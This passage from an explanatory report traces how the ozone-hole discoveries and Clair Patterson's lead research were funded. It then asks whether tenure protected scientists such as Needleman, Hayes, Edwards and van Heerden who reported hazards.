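NASA's satellites had recorded similarly low values. According to Lambright, the agency's scientists took the readings for instrument errors and didn't answer a letter from Farman asking whether they were seeing the same thing. Gavin (2017), in *What did NASA know?*, disputes the usual account of why NASA did not report the hole first. Lambright adds that NASA scientists were already preparing a conference paper on the loss.

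Without NERC's science, the discovery seems more likely to have been delayed by a year or two than by the five to ten years NERC claims, since the satellite data were already in hand and a paper was on the way. NERC also claims that the earlier treaty its science allowed saves Britain about £1.3 billion a year. The consultants Deloitte produced that estimate for NERC, which has an obvious interest in a large number. The British record did, however, show spring ozone levels in the 1950s and 1960s, which a satellite launched in 1978 could not.

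### Two expeditions to find the cause

Scientists had three competing explanations for the hole. The first was that the sun was responsible, because its particles could create nitrogen compounds that destroy ozone. The second, the dynamical theory, was that changes in the circulation were bringing ozone-poor air up from below and nothing was destroying ozone. The third was that chlorine from CFCs was destroying it.

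The chlorine theory needed an extra step, because the usual chain of reactions works poorly at the altitudes where ozone was vanishing. Most chlorine there is bound up in two harmless compounds, chlorine nitrate and hydrogen chloride. Several chemists, including Rowland, proposed that these compounds react on the particles of clouds that form in the extremely cold Antarctic stratosphere. The reactions would release the chlorine, which would then destroy ozone when sunlight returned in spring.

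In March 1986, Watson and his colleagues decided to send a team to Antarctica that year. The National Ozone Expedition, led by Susan Solomon of NOAA, worked from August to November at McMurdo, the National Science Foundation's Antarctic station. Lambright counts 13 members, while Solomon's *The National Ozone Expedition, 1986* counts 18 scientists from four institutions. NASA paid most of the cost, though neither Lambright nor Solomon gives a figure. NOAA, the National Science Foundation and the Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA), the trade group that ran the CFC makers' research program, also contributed. Zurer's *Complex Mission Set To Probe Origins of Antarctic Ozone Hole* (1987) confirms the industry's part, describing the next year's ground team as "again cosponsored" by the same four bodies.

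The team sent up balloons and used instruments on the ground to identify gases overhead by the radiation they absorb or emit. The low level of nitrogen dioxide they found ruled out the solar theory, at least for Antarctica. A group from Stony Brook, in New York, measured chlorine monoxide (ClO), the compound that chlorine forms as it attacks ozone, at 50 to 100 times the level in standard models. Solomon's group found a related compound, chlorine dioxide, at about 50 times the modeled level.

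At a press conference from Antarctica, Solomon announced that the team suspected a chemical cause. Many scientists thought, with reason, that this was premature. Nitrous oxide comes from the ground and thins out with height, so a surplus in the stratosphere would have supported the theory of rising air. The Stony Brook group first reported surprisingly little nitrous oxide, then revised the figure upward, which made some critics suspicious of its chlorine results too. The expedition had also observed the stratosphere from only one site on the ground.

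Watson wanted to send aircraft into the hole in 1987. The Airborne Antarctic Ozone Experiment flew two NASA planes from Punta Arenas in southern Chile. The ER-2, a version of the U-2 spy plane, carried one pilot and 14 experiments to an altitude of about 20 kilometers. A converted DC-8 airliner flew along the lower edge of the hole with seven experiments and the scientists who ran them. James Anderson of Harvard said he needed $400,000 to adapt his balloon instrument to measure chlorine monoxide from the ER-2, and Watson provided the money.

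Zurer put the mission's cost at about $10 million, excluding instrument development, and Lambright gives the same total. *The Airborne Antarctic Ozone Experiment 30 years on* (Tuck, 2017), by the mission's project scientist, gives about $15 million. Tuck's figure may cover more of the partners, since he lists universities and European weather agencies among the funders, along with NASA, NOAA, the National Science Foundation and the CMA.

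The best-known data came from the ER-2's flight on September 16, 1987. According to NOAA, chlorine monoxide rose sharply and ozone dropped as the plane flew south into the ozone hole. Rising air could have lowered the ozone, but it would not have produced so much chlorine monoxide, which forms when chlorine destroys ozone. Over the whole mission, the scientists found that chlorine was removing a few percent of the ozone per day.

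Negotiators agreed on the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that limits CFCs, on the day of that flight. Watson had brought them preliminary results from the expedition, and Tuck recalls that these had an immediate effect on the meeting. But the treaty's first target, a 50 percent cut by 2000, was not based on the finished evidence, which had more influence on the later tightening of the treaty. DuPont, the largest CFC maker, announced in 1988 that it would stop production once it had substitutes, after a panel of 100 scientists blamed CFCs for the hole and reported ozone losses in the north.

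Watson got the aircraft into the ozone hole quickly because he hand-picked his team, funded some of the work without peer review and spent money he had saved for an emergency. A cautious official, or one hostile to the CFC theory, could have used the same discretion to do nothing.

### What the CFC makers paid for

CFC makers raised questions about their product before Rowland did. In July 1972 DuPont invited other manufacturers to a "Seminar on the Ecology of Fluorocarbons", noting in the invitation that nearly a billion pounds of the gases escaped each year and might be accumulating in the air. Representatives of fifteen companies came and set up a joint research fund. By June 1985 the fund had reviewed about 580 proposals and spent or committed about $16.9 million on projects, according to its own summary in *Effect of Chlorofluorocarbons on the Atmosphere* (Block, Magid and Ward, 1985).

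Much of the money went to university chemists. In 1984 the fund backed a study at the University of California, Riverside, of how chlorine nitrate reacts with water vapor and with hydrogen chloride. These two reactions turned out to release chlorine over Antarctica when they take place on cloud particles. Years earlier, a grantee at the University of Illinois had tested both on surfaces coated with sulfuric acid and found them too slow to matter. He may well have been right about that surface, but it differed from the clouds that form over the South Pole.

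The summary also lists pages of papers in refereed journals, so the companies were not simply hiding their results. These papers and the companies' contributions to both Antarctic expeditions make their record much better than the tobacco industry's. One reason may be that others were funding the same science. A company that hid a reaction rate could expect a NASA grantee to measure it within a year or two.

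But the companies kept control of the program. A panel with one voting member from each company directed the research and decided what to fund. The program's budget was also small compared with the government's. The companies expected to commit almost $1.8 million in 1985, when NASA was spending at least ten times as much.

The companies also argued for waiting because the science was unfinished. They could fund honest chemistry and still benefit from each year it took. The 1985 summary, published a month after the Halley Bay paper, conceded that the ozone theory deserved "serious concern", but insisted on measurements as well as theory and maintained, "There is time to perform these necessary experiments without significant risk".

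### What Rowland's job protected

Rowland met all four of a hazard researcher's needs without asking the CFC industry for anything. He was a full professor and former department chairman, a position that ordinarily carries tenure, and the University of California paid his salary. The AEC and its successors paid for the research. For material, he and Molina could measure in their own laboratory how CFCs absorb ultraviolet light, and they took reaction rates from published work. Only the journals had to approve their papers.

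His position did not protect his standing among other chemists. Finlayson-Pitts and colleagues write that seminar invitations stopped for almost a decade and that few graduate students or postdoctoral researchers applied to work with him. Cicerone, who became a close friend, remembered him saying that no chemistry department had invited him to lecture from about 1975 to 1985. One industry group called him an agent of the KGB, the Soviet secret police.

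It is hard to know how much of this the industry caused. Cicerone said the subject was so new that most scientists "didn't feel prepared" to judge it, or thought the link to an everyday product was too big a step. Not everyone shunned Rowland. The National Academy of Sciences elected him a member in 1978, and he and Molina shared a major environmental prize in 1983.

Still, the losses were real, and they would have hurt a younger scientist much more. An assistant professor who got no invitations and few students for several years could easily have failed to win tenure. Molina, a postdoctoral researcher, had no permanent post when the paper came out. Rowland could wait for the evidence, and meanwhile he kept his laboratory running and began tracking methane, another greenhouse gas, in air samples from around the world.

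The British scientists had government jobs, so they didn't have to win a new grant every few years to keep taking readings. But if the superiors who doubted Farman's work had stopped it in 1980, he would have had no other way to get to Halley Bay.

### Curiosity and known hazards

The funders had different aims, and the expensive research came after the danger was known. The amounts below are not adjusted for inflation, though NERC's total may be an exception because NERC does not say whether it was adjusted.

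| Work | Who paid | Recorded cost | What the payer wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rowland and Molina's theory, 1973–74 | AEC | None given | Basic chemistry that Rowland proposed |
| British Antarctic ozone readings | NERC, through the British Antarctic Survey | £14.1 million, 1957–2015 | A long record of the atmosphere |
| NASA's upper atmosphere program | Congress, through NASA | $7.5 million in fiscal 1976; $20–30 million a year in the early 1980s, without satellites | To find out what threatened ozone |
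| Industry research program | CFC makers | $16.9 million by June 1985 | To find out whether CFCs threatened ozone |
| 1986 expedition | Mainly NASA, with NOAA, the National Science Foundation and the CMA | None given | The cause of the hole |
| 1987 flights | Mainly NASA, with the same partners, universities and European weather agencies | $10–15 million | The cause of the hole |

The first two rows show funding for research driven wholly or mostly by curiosity. The DOE Office of Science, which inherited the AEC's research, describes Rowland's support as funding for "hot-atom chemistry", the study of the very energetic atoms produced by nuclear reactions. An official looking for threats to the stratosphere in 1973 would not have started with that budget. As Rowland put it, "one does not always know until well into the work" whether a puzzle is also an environmental problem.

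Funding for research on known hazards also produced important results. If NASA did pay Stolarski and Cicerone, then the chain reaction in which chlorine destroys ozone was first found through research on the space shuttle. They missed CFCs because they were studying rockets and volcanoes. The CFC makers had a research program on the right gas several months before Rowland's proposal, but they didn't find the chain first. Rowland could trace CFCs all the way to the ozone layer because he had chosen the question himself and nobody had limited it to one source of chlorine or one kind of harm.

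A professor's yearly AEC award could not have paid for flying two aircraft and 21 experiments over Antarctica, however. That required an agency with a legal mandate, planes and a budget that had grown for a decade. Congress created the mandate only after Rowland and Molina had given it a reason to.

One success is also weak evidence of how often funding curiosity-driven research uncovers a hazard. The Atomic Energy Commission paid for about 17 years of Rowland's research before he began studying CFCs, and it paid many other chemists who never found anything dangerous. In 1956, a government looking for the next such hazard could not have known which of these chemists to fund.

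## How did Clair Patterson keep working on lead after the oil companies withdrew?

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), showed in the 1960s that industry had spread lead across the planet, much of it from gasoline. Oil companies had been paying for part of his research, but they stopped. He continued with federal money, which other scientists usually helped him win, and Caltech kept him on its staff. Tenure doesn't explain how he kept working, because he became a professor only in 1989, three years before he retired.

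Much of the story comes from two accounts Patterson gave from memory. The fuller one is *Clair C. Patterson* (1995), an interview with the Caltech Archives nine months before he died. The other is an August 1992 letter to Herbert Needleman, who also researched lead and who summarized the letter in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* (1998).

### Dating the Earth for the Atomic Energy Commission

Patterson began measuring lead in 1948 as a graduate student at the University of Chicago, under the chemist Harrison Brown. Uranium decays into lead at a known rate, so the mix of lead isotopes (atoms of lead with different weights) in a rock can show its age. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) paid for the work and published some of it in a report, Patterson's *The Isotopic Composition of Trace Quantities of Lead and Calcium* (1951).

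After his doctorate, Patterson asked the AEC for money to measure the age of the Earth, and it turned him down. Brown rewrote the proposal in his own name, stressing how useful the research would be, and the AEC paid. In 1952 Patterson followed Brown to Caltech, where Brown got AEC money to build him a laboratory. The next year Patterson used lead from an iron meteorite to calculate that the Earth was about 4.5 billion years old.

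Brown kept the AEC interested by talking about uranium. He calculated that ordinary granite held enough to yield many times the energy needed to grind up the rock. Patterson, who wanted to know how the continents had formed, called these arguments "fibs" and said that his own plainer proposals failed. Sherwood Rowland could include his question about CFCs in his yearly AEC proposal, but Patterson needed someone else to make the case for his research.

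The dating work also taught him to measure tiny amounts of lead. Stray lead from the air, the chemicals and people's hair kept spoiling his samples, so he built a laboratory clean enough to keep it out. Other chemists had not done this, and many of their figures for "natural" lead were far too high.

### Oil money and lead in the sea

After four or five years, Brown turned to the oil companies for funding. Patterson wanted to study ocean-floor mud, and Brown persuaded a consortium of companies that lead isotopes could help them identify the layers they drilled through. By Patterson's account, the companies paid "huge amounts" every year for research that had nothing to do with oil. The money probably came through the American Petroleum Institute, the trade group that Needleman names.

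Ocean sediments showed how fast lead had settled on the sea floor before people began mining it. According to *Clair Cameron Patterson*, a memoir by Tilton (1998), a fellow student from Chicago, Patterson and Tsaihwa Chow calculated in 1962 that people were releasing about 80 times as much lead each year as ocean sediments took up. They called the figure provisional because much of the data was poor. In 1963 Patterson and Mitsunobu Tatsumoto reported that surface water held 3 to 10 times as much lead as deep ocean water. The two layers mix very slowly, so the extra lead at the surface had to be recent. Patterson calculated that gasoline could easily account for it.

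Snow from Mount Lassen in northern California strengthened the case. According to a 2015 Caltech account, the snow was 10 to 100 times as contaminated as the sea, and its lead isotopes matched those in Los Angeles air and San Diego gasoline.

Oil money had therefore helped pay for evidence against an oil product. The companies had not chosen Patterson's question, and there is no sign that they could veto his papers, but they could decline to renew his funding.

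### After he blamed gasoline

In September 1965 Patterson published a long article estimating that many Americans had more than 100 times the natural level of lead in their blood. Until then, most data on lead and health had come from Robert Kehoe, whose laboratory the industry funded. Kehoe had reviewed the manuscript and recommended publishing it so that Patterson could "display" his own faults.

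Visitors from the Ethyl Corporation, which made the lead additive, then offered Patterson research money. He saw this as an attempt to "buy me out" and answered with a lecture predicting that scientists would show Ethyl was poisoning people. He later made four claims about what happened to his funding and his job.

| Claim | Where Patterson made it | What other records add |
|---|---|---|
| The oil industry ended its funding | 1992 letter and 1995 interview | No direct confirmation |
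| The Public Health Service did not renew his contract | 1992 letter | He publicly criticized the Service in 1966 |
| Oil companies pressed the AEC to drop him | 1995 interview | A 1969 contract number suggests that the AEC kept paying |
| Some Caltech trustees tried to get him fired | 1992 letter | Caltech kept him |

Patterson was recalling events from almost 30 years earlier. Tilton used Patterson's letters at Caltech for his memoir but mentions neither the lost contracts nor the trustees. That collection, the *Clair C. Patterson papers* at the Caltech Archives, fills 63 linear feet and is open to researchers, so contract files or letters there might confirm or contradict Patterson's account.

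The claim that Patterson lost the oil money is the most believable of the four, since the companies had an obvious motive and he told the story twice. But he also said that Brown distanced himself at that point and stopped asking the companies for money, so some of the funding may have ended because nobody applied for it. The companies might also have tired of paying for research that never helped them find oil.

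The Public Health Service had its own reasons to be annoyed with Patterson. It had worked with the lead industry on the Tri-City Study, a survey of lead in three American cities, and his 1965 article called on health officials to reconsider their role. In June 1966 he told a Senate subcommittee that health agencies should not work so closely with the industry. He wanted officials to distinguish natural levels of lead from merely typical ones. The chairman, Edmund Muskie, asked whether that was a logical approach. "Not if your purpose is to sell lead," Patterson replied. When Muskie said he didn't think that was the Service's purpose, Patterson answered that its cooperation with the industry was then hard to understand.

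But the Service was divided over the industry's position. Its head, the Surgeon General, warned at the same hearings that low levels of lead might harm children and pregnant women. Patterson told Muskie he had "both friends and antagonists" in the Service. He later received money from NIH, which was part of the Service, so any break with it was temporary.

If the oil companies did press the AEC to drop Patterson, they seem to have failed. His main paper on polar snow was Chow, Patterson and Murozumi's *Chemical Concentrations of Pollutant Lead Aerosols, Terrestrial Dusts, and Sea Salts* (1969). Its catalog entry lists a Caltech contract, AT(04-3)-427, whose number is in a format the AEC used. The AEC was therefore probably still paying for some of the work.

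At least one research firm, Isotopes, Inc., saw a market for challenging Patterson. In *Sources of Lead in Ancient and Modern Environments*, Schuts offered the Lead Industries Association a research program that included a critique of Patterson's estimates. The firm called his approach largely theoretical and said there was too little evidence to confirm or refute it. That was a fair criticism of the 1965 article, which relied heavily on calculation. Measuring lead in old ice was one way to answer it.

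### Getting to the ice

Snow that never melts preserves a yearly record of what was in the air. Patterson needed money, transport and partners to reach it, and he got them largely by joining other people's projects. Scientists at other universities, who were better at persuading funders, wrote joint proposals with him and split the money. His share could cover his laboratory, visiting colleagues and salary. His collaborators could then cite his measurements as a success when they applied again.

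Patterson named the National Science Foundation, NIH and the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare among his sponsors, though he admitted, "I can't really remember how this was financed". He also credited the International Geophysical Year, but that ended in 1958, several years before the ice work, so he may have meant the polar programs that followed it. The army provided transport in Greenland and the navy in Antarctica.

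The fieldwork needed that military help. Lead was about 1,000 times scarcer in the snow than in the "pure" water most laboratories used, so Patterson needed huge samples. Each began as a block about two feet on a side, which would weigh about 200 kilograms if solid ice. The team cleaned its equipment in vats of acid in California, sealed it in plastic and sent it out on large cargo planes. Wearing acid-cleaned plastic suits and gloves, they sawed the blocks from the walls of a tunnel, shaved off the outer layers and melted the rest in a hut. Murozumi, Chow and Patterson took some of their samples 80 kilometers from Camp Century, an army base in northern Greenland.

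The team's first report, Murozumi, Chow and Patterson's *Concentrations of common lead in Greenland snows* (1965), described a very large increase in lead in recent snow. The 1969 paper found that lead in Greenland ice had risen about 300-fold over 3,000 years. Modern snow there held more than 100 times as much lead as preindustrial snow, according to Tilton, and most of the increase had come in the previous century. The first Antarctic results showed a rise about a tenth as large, and later work with less contamination lowered that estimate to a factor of two.

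For more than a decade, hardly anyone could check the Greenland figures. Two other groups reported 45 and 70 nanograms of lead per kilogram in Greenland ice from before 1900, and found no rise before that date. In a Caltech thesis, Ng (1982) reported only 1.6 nanograms per kilogram in 5,000-year-old ice, which suggests that contamination had inflated the other readings. *Natural concentrations of lead in ancient Arctic and Antarctic ice*, which Ng and Patterson published in 1981 with National Science Foundation support, confirmed the 300-fold rise.

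This confirmation came from Patterson's own laboratory, so it was not fully independent. But Claude Boutron, a French scientist whose high Antarctic readings Ng had rejected, later published with Patterson. In 1991 Boutron and other colleagues reported that lead in Greenland snow had fallen by a factor of 7.5 in about 20 years, during which the United States had been removing lead from gasoline.

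### A senior research fellow

Caltech's 1965–66 bulletin lists Patterson as a senior research fellow in geochemistry, below Brown and nine other professors in the same division. The introduction to *Duck Soup and Lead* (1997), an edited version of the interview, traces his career from research fellow in 1952 to senior research associate and, in 1989, professor. A newspaper obituary, *Clair C. Patterson, Who Established Earth's Age, Is Dead at 73*, also dates the professorship to 1989.

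Patterson may have been able to get tenure much earlier. He said he had once turned down a professorship at Caltech, but he gave no date. He thought young scientists should seek discoveries rather than tenure, and complained that most professors "just lay back" once they had it. He preferred a guaranteed term of 10 to 15 years, followed by peer review. If Caltech made its offer before 1965, it was already committed to keeping him. But because he refused the offer, he would have had no right to a hearing if Caltech changed its mind.

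Patterson's pay was less secure than a professor's because he was raising at least some of it from grants. But Robert Sharp, the chairman of his division, supported him. In the early 1960s Patterson spent a year at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and thought it might offer him a post. He told Sharp he wanted to stay at Caltech, and Sharp, afraid of losing him, raised his salary. Patterson said that Sharp later did his best to protect him from the oil companies and may have helped him get money from the National Science Foundation.

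According to the 1992 letter, the trustees complained to the chairman. Sharp was chairman in 1965–66, so they probably went to him. Without tenure, Patterson would have depended on Sharp and the Caltech administration to refuse the trustees.

### Left off the lead panel

Caltech could protect Patterson's job but not his place among the government's advisers. In 1970 the EPA, under pressure to regulate leaded gasoline, paid the National Research Council, an arm of the National Academy of Sciences, to review the evidence on airborne lead. The Council's staff chose the committee by asking people they knew and trusted for names.

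They passed over Patterson and three other scientists who had long studied lead and thought it dangerous, although one of them, Chow, became a consultant. According to Needleman, nobody on the committee had worked on airborne lead. The other consultants included Kehoe and employees of DuPont and Ethyl. The committee asked a DuPont scientist who had claimed for years that the additive was harmless to write two sections, including the one on the additive.

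An Academy staff member told *Science* that two of the excluded scientists might have disrupted the committee. Needleman gives no such explanation for Patterson's exclusion. The staff could reasonably have seen him as a campaigner, since he had lobbied California's governor and the Senate, but the Ethyl employee on the committee was not impartial either.

The committee found no conclusive evidence that lead in air at less than 2 micrograms per cubic meter added to the lead in people's blood. The industry presented this as proof of safety, but the EPA still announced in December 1973 that it would cut lead in gasoline by 60 to 65 percent. Moseman's *This Caltech Scientist's Legacy Is a Less Toxic World* describes a study of hair from Utah that shows the long-term effect of the lead bans. Lead in the samples fell from as much as 100 parts per million before the 1970s to less than 1 by 2024.

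In 1978 the Council appointed Patterson to its next lead panel. The majority accepted that typical lead levels in air were at least 10 times the natural level, and far higher in cities, but asked for more research. Patterson wrote a 78-page dissent calling for immediate efforts to get lead out of gasoline, food cans, paint and glazes.

### What saved the work

Patterson kept working after the oil companies stopped funding him because no single funder could close his laboratory. The AEC, the National Science Foundation and NIH had little to lose if gasoline proved harmful, and the army and navy could carry his equipment without the oil companies' approval.

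Patterson had several funders, but he needed allies to win their grants. Even Brown may not have broken with him completely. In May 1966 Brown's wife, Rudd, a California state official, assured the governor's office that "Patterson is not a nut". Two months later the governor signed a bill requiring the state to set air quality standards.

Patterson could also offer his allies a skill that few other scientists had. He could measure very small amounts of lead, and researchers came from Britain, France, Japan and Australia to learn how. He was already well known at the National Science Foundation for his work on the age of the Earth. A younger scientist with the same suspicions about gasoline, but without a rare skill or a famous result, would have been much less likely to find partners.

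Caltech also helped, and Patterson doubted that he could have had the same career anywhere else. But because he had no tenure, he depended on the goodwill of particular people, above all Sharp. Tenure would have protected him better from the trustees, though it would not have paid for his clean laboratory or his team's travel to Greenland.

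## Does tenure protect scientists who report hazards?

Tenure makes it harder for a university to dismiss a scientist over an unwelcome finding, but a tenured scientist can still lose the money, equipment or time needed for the research. Patterson had no tenure and relied on his division chairman to protect him. In three later American cases, a senior professor angered a manufacturer or a government agency and kept his post. In a fourth, a researcher without tenure blamed the Army Corps of Engineers for the flooding of New Orleans, and his university let him go.

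| Scientist | Post | Who paid for the disputed work | Who objected | What happened to the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert Needleman, Pittsburgh | Professor of psychiatry and pediatrics | Federal grants | Two psychologists who had worked for the lead industry's side | Kept it |
| Tyrone Hayes, Berkeley | Assistant professor, with tenure from 2000 | At first, the herbicide's maker | Syngenta, the maker | Kept it, but lost laboratory funding in 2013 |
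| Marc Edwards, Virginia Tech | Tenured professor | National Science Foundation and his own savings | City, state and federal officials | Kept it |
| Ivor van Heerden, Louisiana State | Research professor without tenure | State of Louisiana | University administrators | Lost it in 2010 |

### Three professors who kept their jobs

Needleman reported in 1979 that children with more lead in their baby teeth scored lower on intelligence tests, even when they had no symptoms of poisoning. By 1991 he was a professor at the University of Pittsburgh, at a rank that usually carries tenure. That October his dean told him the medical school was looking into charges of scientific misconduct. Two psychologists, Claire Ernhart and Sandra Scarr, had accused him of choosing his subjects and statistical methods in ways that could exaggerate the effect of lead. Both had been witnesses for the defense in a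 lawsuit over lead pollution.

Federal funding did not protect Needleman, and it probably gave his accusers a way to challenge his work. A lawyer sent their complaint to NIH's Office of Scientific Integrity, which policed research funded by federal health agencies, and officials there told the university to investigate. The office would have had no authority over a scientist with only private funding.

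Needleman's rank didn't stop the inquiry. The 1940 Statement's safeguards apply to dismissal, and a misconduct inquiry is a separate procedure. Needleman (1992) recounts in *Salem Comes to the National Institutes of Health* that the dean refused to put outside experts in Needleman's fields on the hearing board, replace two members he thought had conflicts of interest, or open the hearings to the public.

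Needleman's position gave him colleagues to appeal to. The Faculty Assembly and Faculty Senate each voted unanimously for open hearings, and almost 400 scientists signed a petition. Needleman also sued in federal court, and the university then agreed to its first open hearing. In April 1992 he questioned both accusers in front of scientists and reporters, and Scarr agreed with the chairman that she had suspicions but no specific charge. The board unanimously cleared him of misconduct the next month. An untenured scientist could also have sued, but would have been suing the people who decided whether to renew that scientist's contract.

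The administration argued that secrecy protected the process and the reputation of the accused. According to Pitt Med, the medical school's magazine, the board judged Needleman's conclusions robust but told him to correct his descriptions of some methods and to share his full data with any interested scholar. His accusers remained dissatisfied, and *Of whistleblowers, investigators, and judges*, a reply from their side, complains of his "sarcasm and innuendoes".

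The inquiry took seven months from the dean's notice to the verdict. Goodman reports in *Scientists Exonerated By ORI Report Lingering Wounds* that Needleman had "no original ideas" while the case was pending. Pittsburgh also had no automatic duty to pay legal fees for a professor in his position. Its administrators did not agree to reimburse people cleared of misconduct until 2001, according to University Times' *Pitt will pay legal fees incurred during internal proceedings* (2001).

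Tyrone Hayes, a biologist at the University of California, Berkeley, faced opposition from the maker of atrazine, a herbicide that American farmers spray on more than half their corn. He had studied atrazine at the maker's request, which reached him through a consulting firm, Ecorisk. SEJ's *After Tyrone Hayes Said Atrazine Was Harmful, Its Maker Pursued Him*, an extract from a magazine profile, dates Syngenta's request to about 1998. Syngenta did not exist until 2000, so the request must have come from a predecessor. Hayes said in GMWatch's *The Price of Research*, a reposted 2003 article, that he probably would never have looked at atrazine without the request.

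Berkeley hired Hayes in 1994 and gave him tenure in 2000, according to a speaker's biography on a UNC website. He therefore began the atrazine work before he had tenure, but the company wanted him to do it then. He later reported that low doses disrupted the sexual development of male frogs.

A lawsuit later made public the notes of Syngenta's communications manager. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Syngenta Harassed the Scientist Who Exposed Risks of its Herbicide Atrazine* lists some of her ideas for undermining Hayes, which included third-party critiques of his science, rebuttals of his public appearances, "contact Berkeley" and "investigate wife". Critiques and rebuttals are a normal part of science, and Syngenta had a serious case to make, since the EPA concluded in 2007 that atrazine did not harm the sexual development of frogs. But investigating a critic's wife has no place in a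 scientific dispute, and a company's call to the university could have ended the career of someone on a one-year contract.

Hayes stayed on the faculty, but tenure did not oblige Berkeley to pay for his laboratory. The university cut the lab's financing in August 2013, according to SEJ's *Berkeley Prof Who Questioned Atrazine's Safety Loses Lab Financing* (2013).

Marc Edwards, an engineer at Virginia Tech who studies corroding pipes, warned in 2003 that there was lead in the tap water of Washington, D.C., and spent a decade fighting local and federal officials over it. In 2015 an EPA employee, acting as a volunteer, told him about a child with lead poisoning in Flint, Michigan. The city had switched its water supply in April 2014 and, to save money, left out the chemical that keeps pipes from corroding. Thirty samples from the kitchen tap in the child's home averaged more than 2,000 parts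 per billion of lead, over 200 times the World Health Organization's limit.

That August, Edwards and two colleagues asked the National Science Foundation for a rapid response grant, which its staff can approve without outside review. Their proposal, *Synergistic Impacts of Corrosive Water and Interrupted Corrosion Control* (Edwards, Pruden and Falkinham, 2015), was to compare Flint's water mains with those of neighboring towns and give residents 300 sampling kits. Each resident would leave the water standing for more than six hours, then fill one bottle immediately, another after 45 seconds and a third after five minutes. The authorities had been running the taps for at least five minutes the night before they sampled, which can hide lead. The researchers also allowed that the officials could be right, in which case the problem might mainly be the water's color and taste.

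Residents returned 277 of the kits, according to Augusta Free Press' *Virginia Tech engineering professor heads to Flint, Michigan*, and the samples showed high lead even in homes at relatively low risk. The foundation was a good funder for this work because it had no responsibility for Flint's water. Residents could also sample their own taps without the city's permission. ENR's *Engineering Ethics* reports that Edwards also used his own money and his wife's minivan, so the grant apparently did not cover everything.

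Officials had said that anyone worried about lead in Flint's water could relax, and some academics believed them. According to an interviewer for The Chronicle of Higher Education (2016), university researchers in Flint had reasoned that the state employed 50 epidemiologists who called the water safe, so they would study something less settled. Edwards gave a harsher explanation. "You are your funding network as a professor," he said, and a professor who criticizes an agency can destroy a network that took 25 years to build. He said he had done this himself and had lost friends and thousands of dollars as a result.

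The damage to Edwards wasn't permanent. In 2018 the EPA, one of the agencies he had attacked, gave four universities $1.9 million to study lead in drinking water, with Edwards in charge, according to Virginia Tech (2018). By then Flint had made him famous, and a less well-known critic might not have received the money.

### Van Heerden and the levees

Ivor van Heerden, a coastal geologist, joined Louisiana State University (LSU) in 1992 as a research professor on grant money. The state paid his salary from 1997 onward, for his last 13 years there. But LSU did not let research professors earn tenure, and he worked on renewable contracts. He became deputy director of the university's Hurricane Center, where he and his colleagues modeled the flooding that a major storm could cause.

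After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in August 2005, the Army Corps of Engineers said that the storm had been too big for the levees it had built and that water had poured over the top. Van Heerden and two colleagues inspected the levees. They found lines of debris below the tops of some, and behind some walls they found none of the trenches that falling water would have dug. They concluded that many of the levees had simply broken. Louisiana's transportation department then commissioned a team led by van Heerden to find out why.

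The state had hired van Heerden to study the causes of the flooding, and LSU had been giving him university caps and ties to wear on television. AAUP's *Academic Freedom and Tenure*, a 2011 investigation, describes how quickly LSU's attitude changed. A vice provost wrote that "we must get him on the team and have him change his story". In November 2005 two vice chancellors met with van Heerden and reminded him which office paid his salary. He recorded afterward that he had agreed to stop talking to reporters because they said it was hurting LSU's chances of getting federal funds. One of the vice chancellors replied that no topic was off limits but that it would not be useful for LSU to be associated with "efforts aimed at causation".

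In 2007 he asked for priority on the university's supercomputer to track two storms, but did not get it. The next year his senior colleagues split seven to seven on renewing his appointment, and the department chairman gave him one more year. In April 2009 the interim dean told him that the following year would be his last. The dean gave no reason and did not wait for the department's annual review.

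LSU blamed tight budgets, according to Inside Higher Ed. The Washington Times (2009) reported that officials planned to reshape the Hurricane Center's research. The chairman had also been asking him for years to publish more journal articles. After the dean's decision, the senior faculty voted eight to four against renewal, with four abstentions. An earlier review had found that he published less than the department's norm, but explained that his job was largely to advise public agencies.

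The AAUP's investigators concluded that LSU had ended Ivor van Heerden's appointment largely in retaliation for his views on the levees. The AAUP exists partly to defend tenure. LSU's administration, citing van Heerden's lawsuit, declined to take part, so the investigators had to rely on emails and testimony for the administration's side. In one damaging email exchange about publicity for his team's report, administrators discussed making sure that politicians could tell "the difference between Ivor and the rest of LSU".

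Van Heerden sued in February 2010. LSU argued that he had criticized the Corps as a faculty member, although its own vice chancellors had insisted in 2005 that he spoke to the press only as a citizen. The distinction matters because American public employees have weaker free speech rights when they speak as part of their jobs. A federal judge disagreed with LSU and let the speech claim go forward, according to Claims Journal's *Employment Didn't Muzzle Fired Scientist in Hurricane Katrina Case* (2011), but rejected his claim for breach of contract. By February 2013, van Heerden had been out of his job for almost three years. The two sides settled that month, a week before trial, and neither would discuss the terms, according to The Lens' *Ivor van Heerden, LSU settle wrongful termination lawsuit* (2013).

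With tenure, van Heerden could have made LSU state a cause for dismissing him and defend it at a hearing. The AAUP argued that 12 years of full-time service entitled him to this even without tenure, but LSU's rules did not grant it. The dean would not give a reason, so a hearing would have been a real obstacle for LSU.

Van Heerden and the other three differed in more than tenure. Raymond Seed led a Berkeley team that studied the same levees for the National Science Foundation. He wrote that someone had approached Berkeley "in an inappropriate manner" too, and that the university had rebuffed the pressure. Seed was praising his own employer, but a richer and more confident university probably finds it easier to refuse. Tenure also did not always protect faculty at LSU. The university later dismissed a tenured education professor with 18 years of good reviews after complaints unrelated to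 hazards, according to AAUP's *Supplementary Report on LSU Censure*.

### Do scientists take more risks after tenure?

Famous cases are a poor guide to how most scientists behave, because a professor who drops an awkward subject leaves no record of it. *Tenure and research trajectories* (Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of how research changes with tenure. It tracked the papers of 12,611 American professors in 15 disciplines who got tenure between 2012 and 2015, covering the five years before and after tenure.

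The researchers called a paper novel if it drew on an unusual combination of earlier work, and a hit if its citations put it in the top 5 percent for its subfield and year. After tenure, the share of novel papers rose and the share of hits fell. About two-thirds of the professors took up at least one new topic and about a third dropped one, but nearly all kept working on something they had studied before.

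This is what one would expect if job security encourages scientists to take risks, but Tripodi and colleagues describe the finding as a correlation. Novelty rose without a sharp break in the year of tenure, so age or experience might explain some of the increase. Publication rates did change sharply around tenure, climbing until about the year before and then leveling off or falling. The researchers found no such change among people from similar doctoral programs who had no tenure, had moved to Europe or had joined government laboratories. This comparison is good evidence that the tenure system affects how much professors publish, but weaker evidence about which risks they take.

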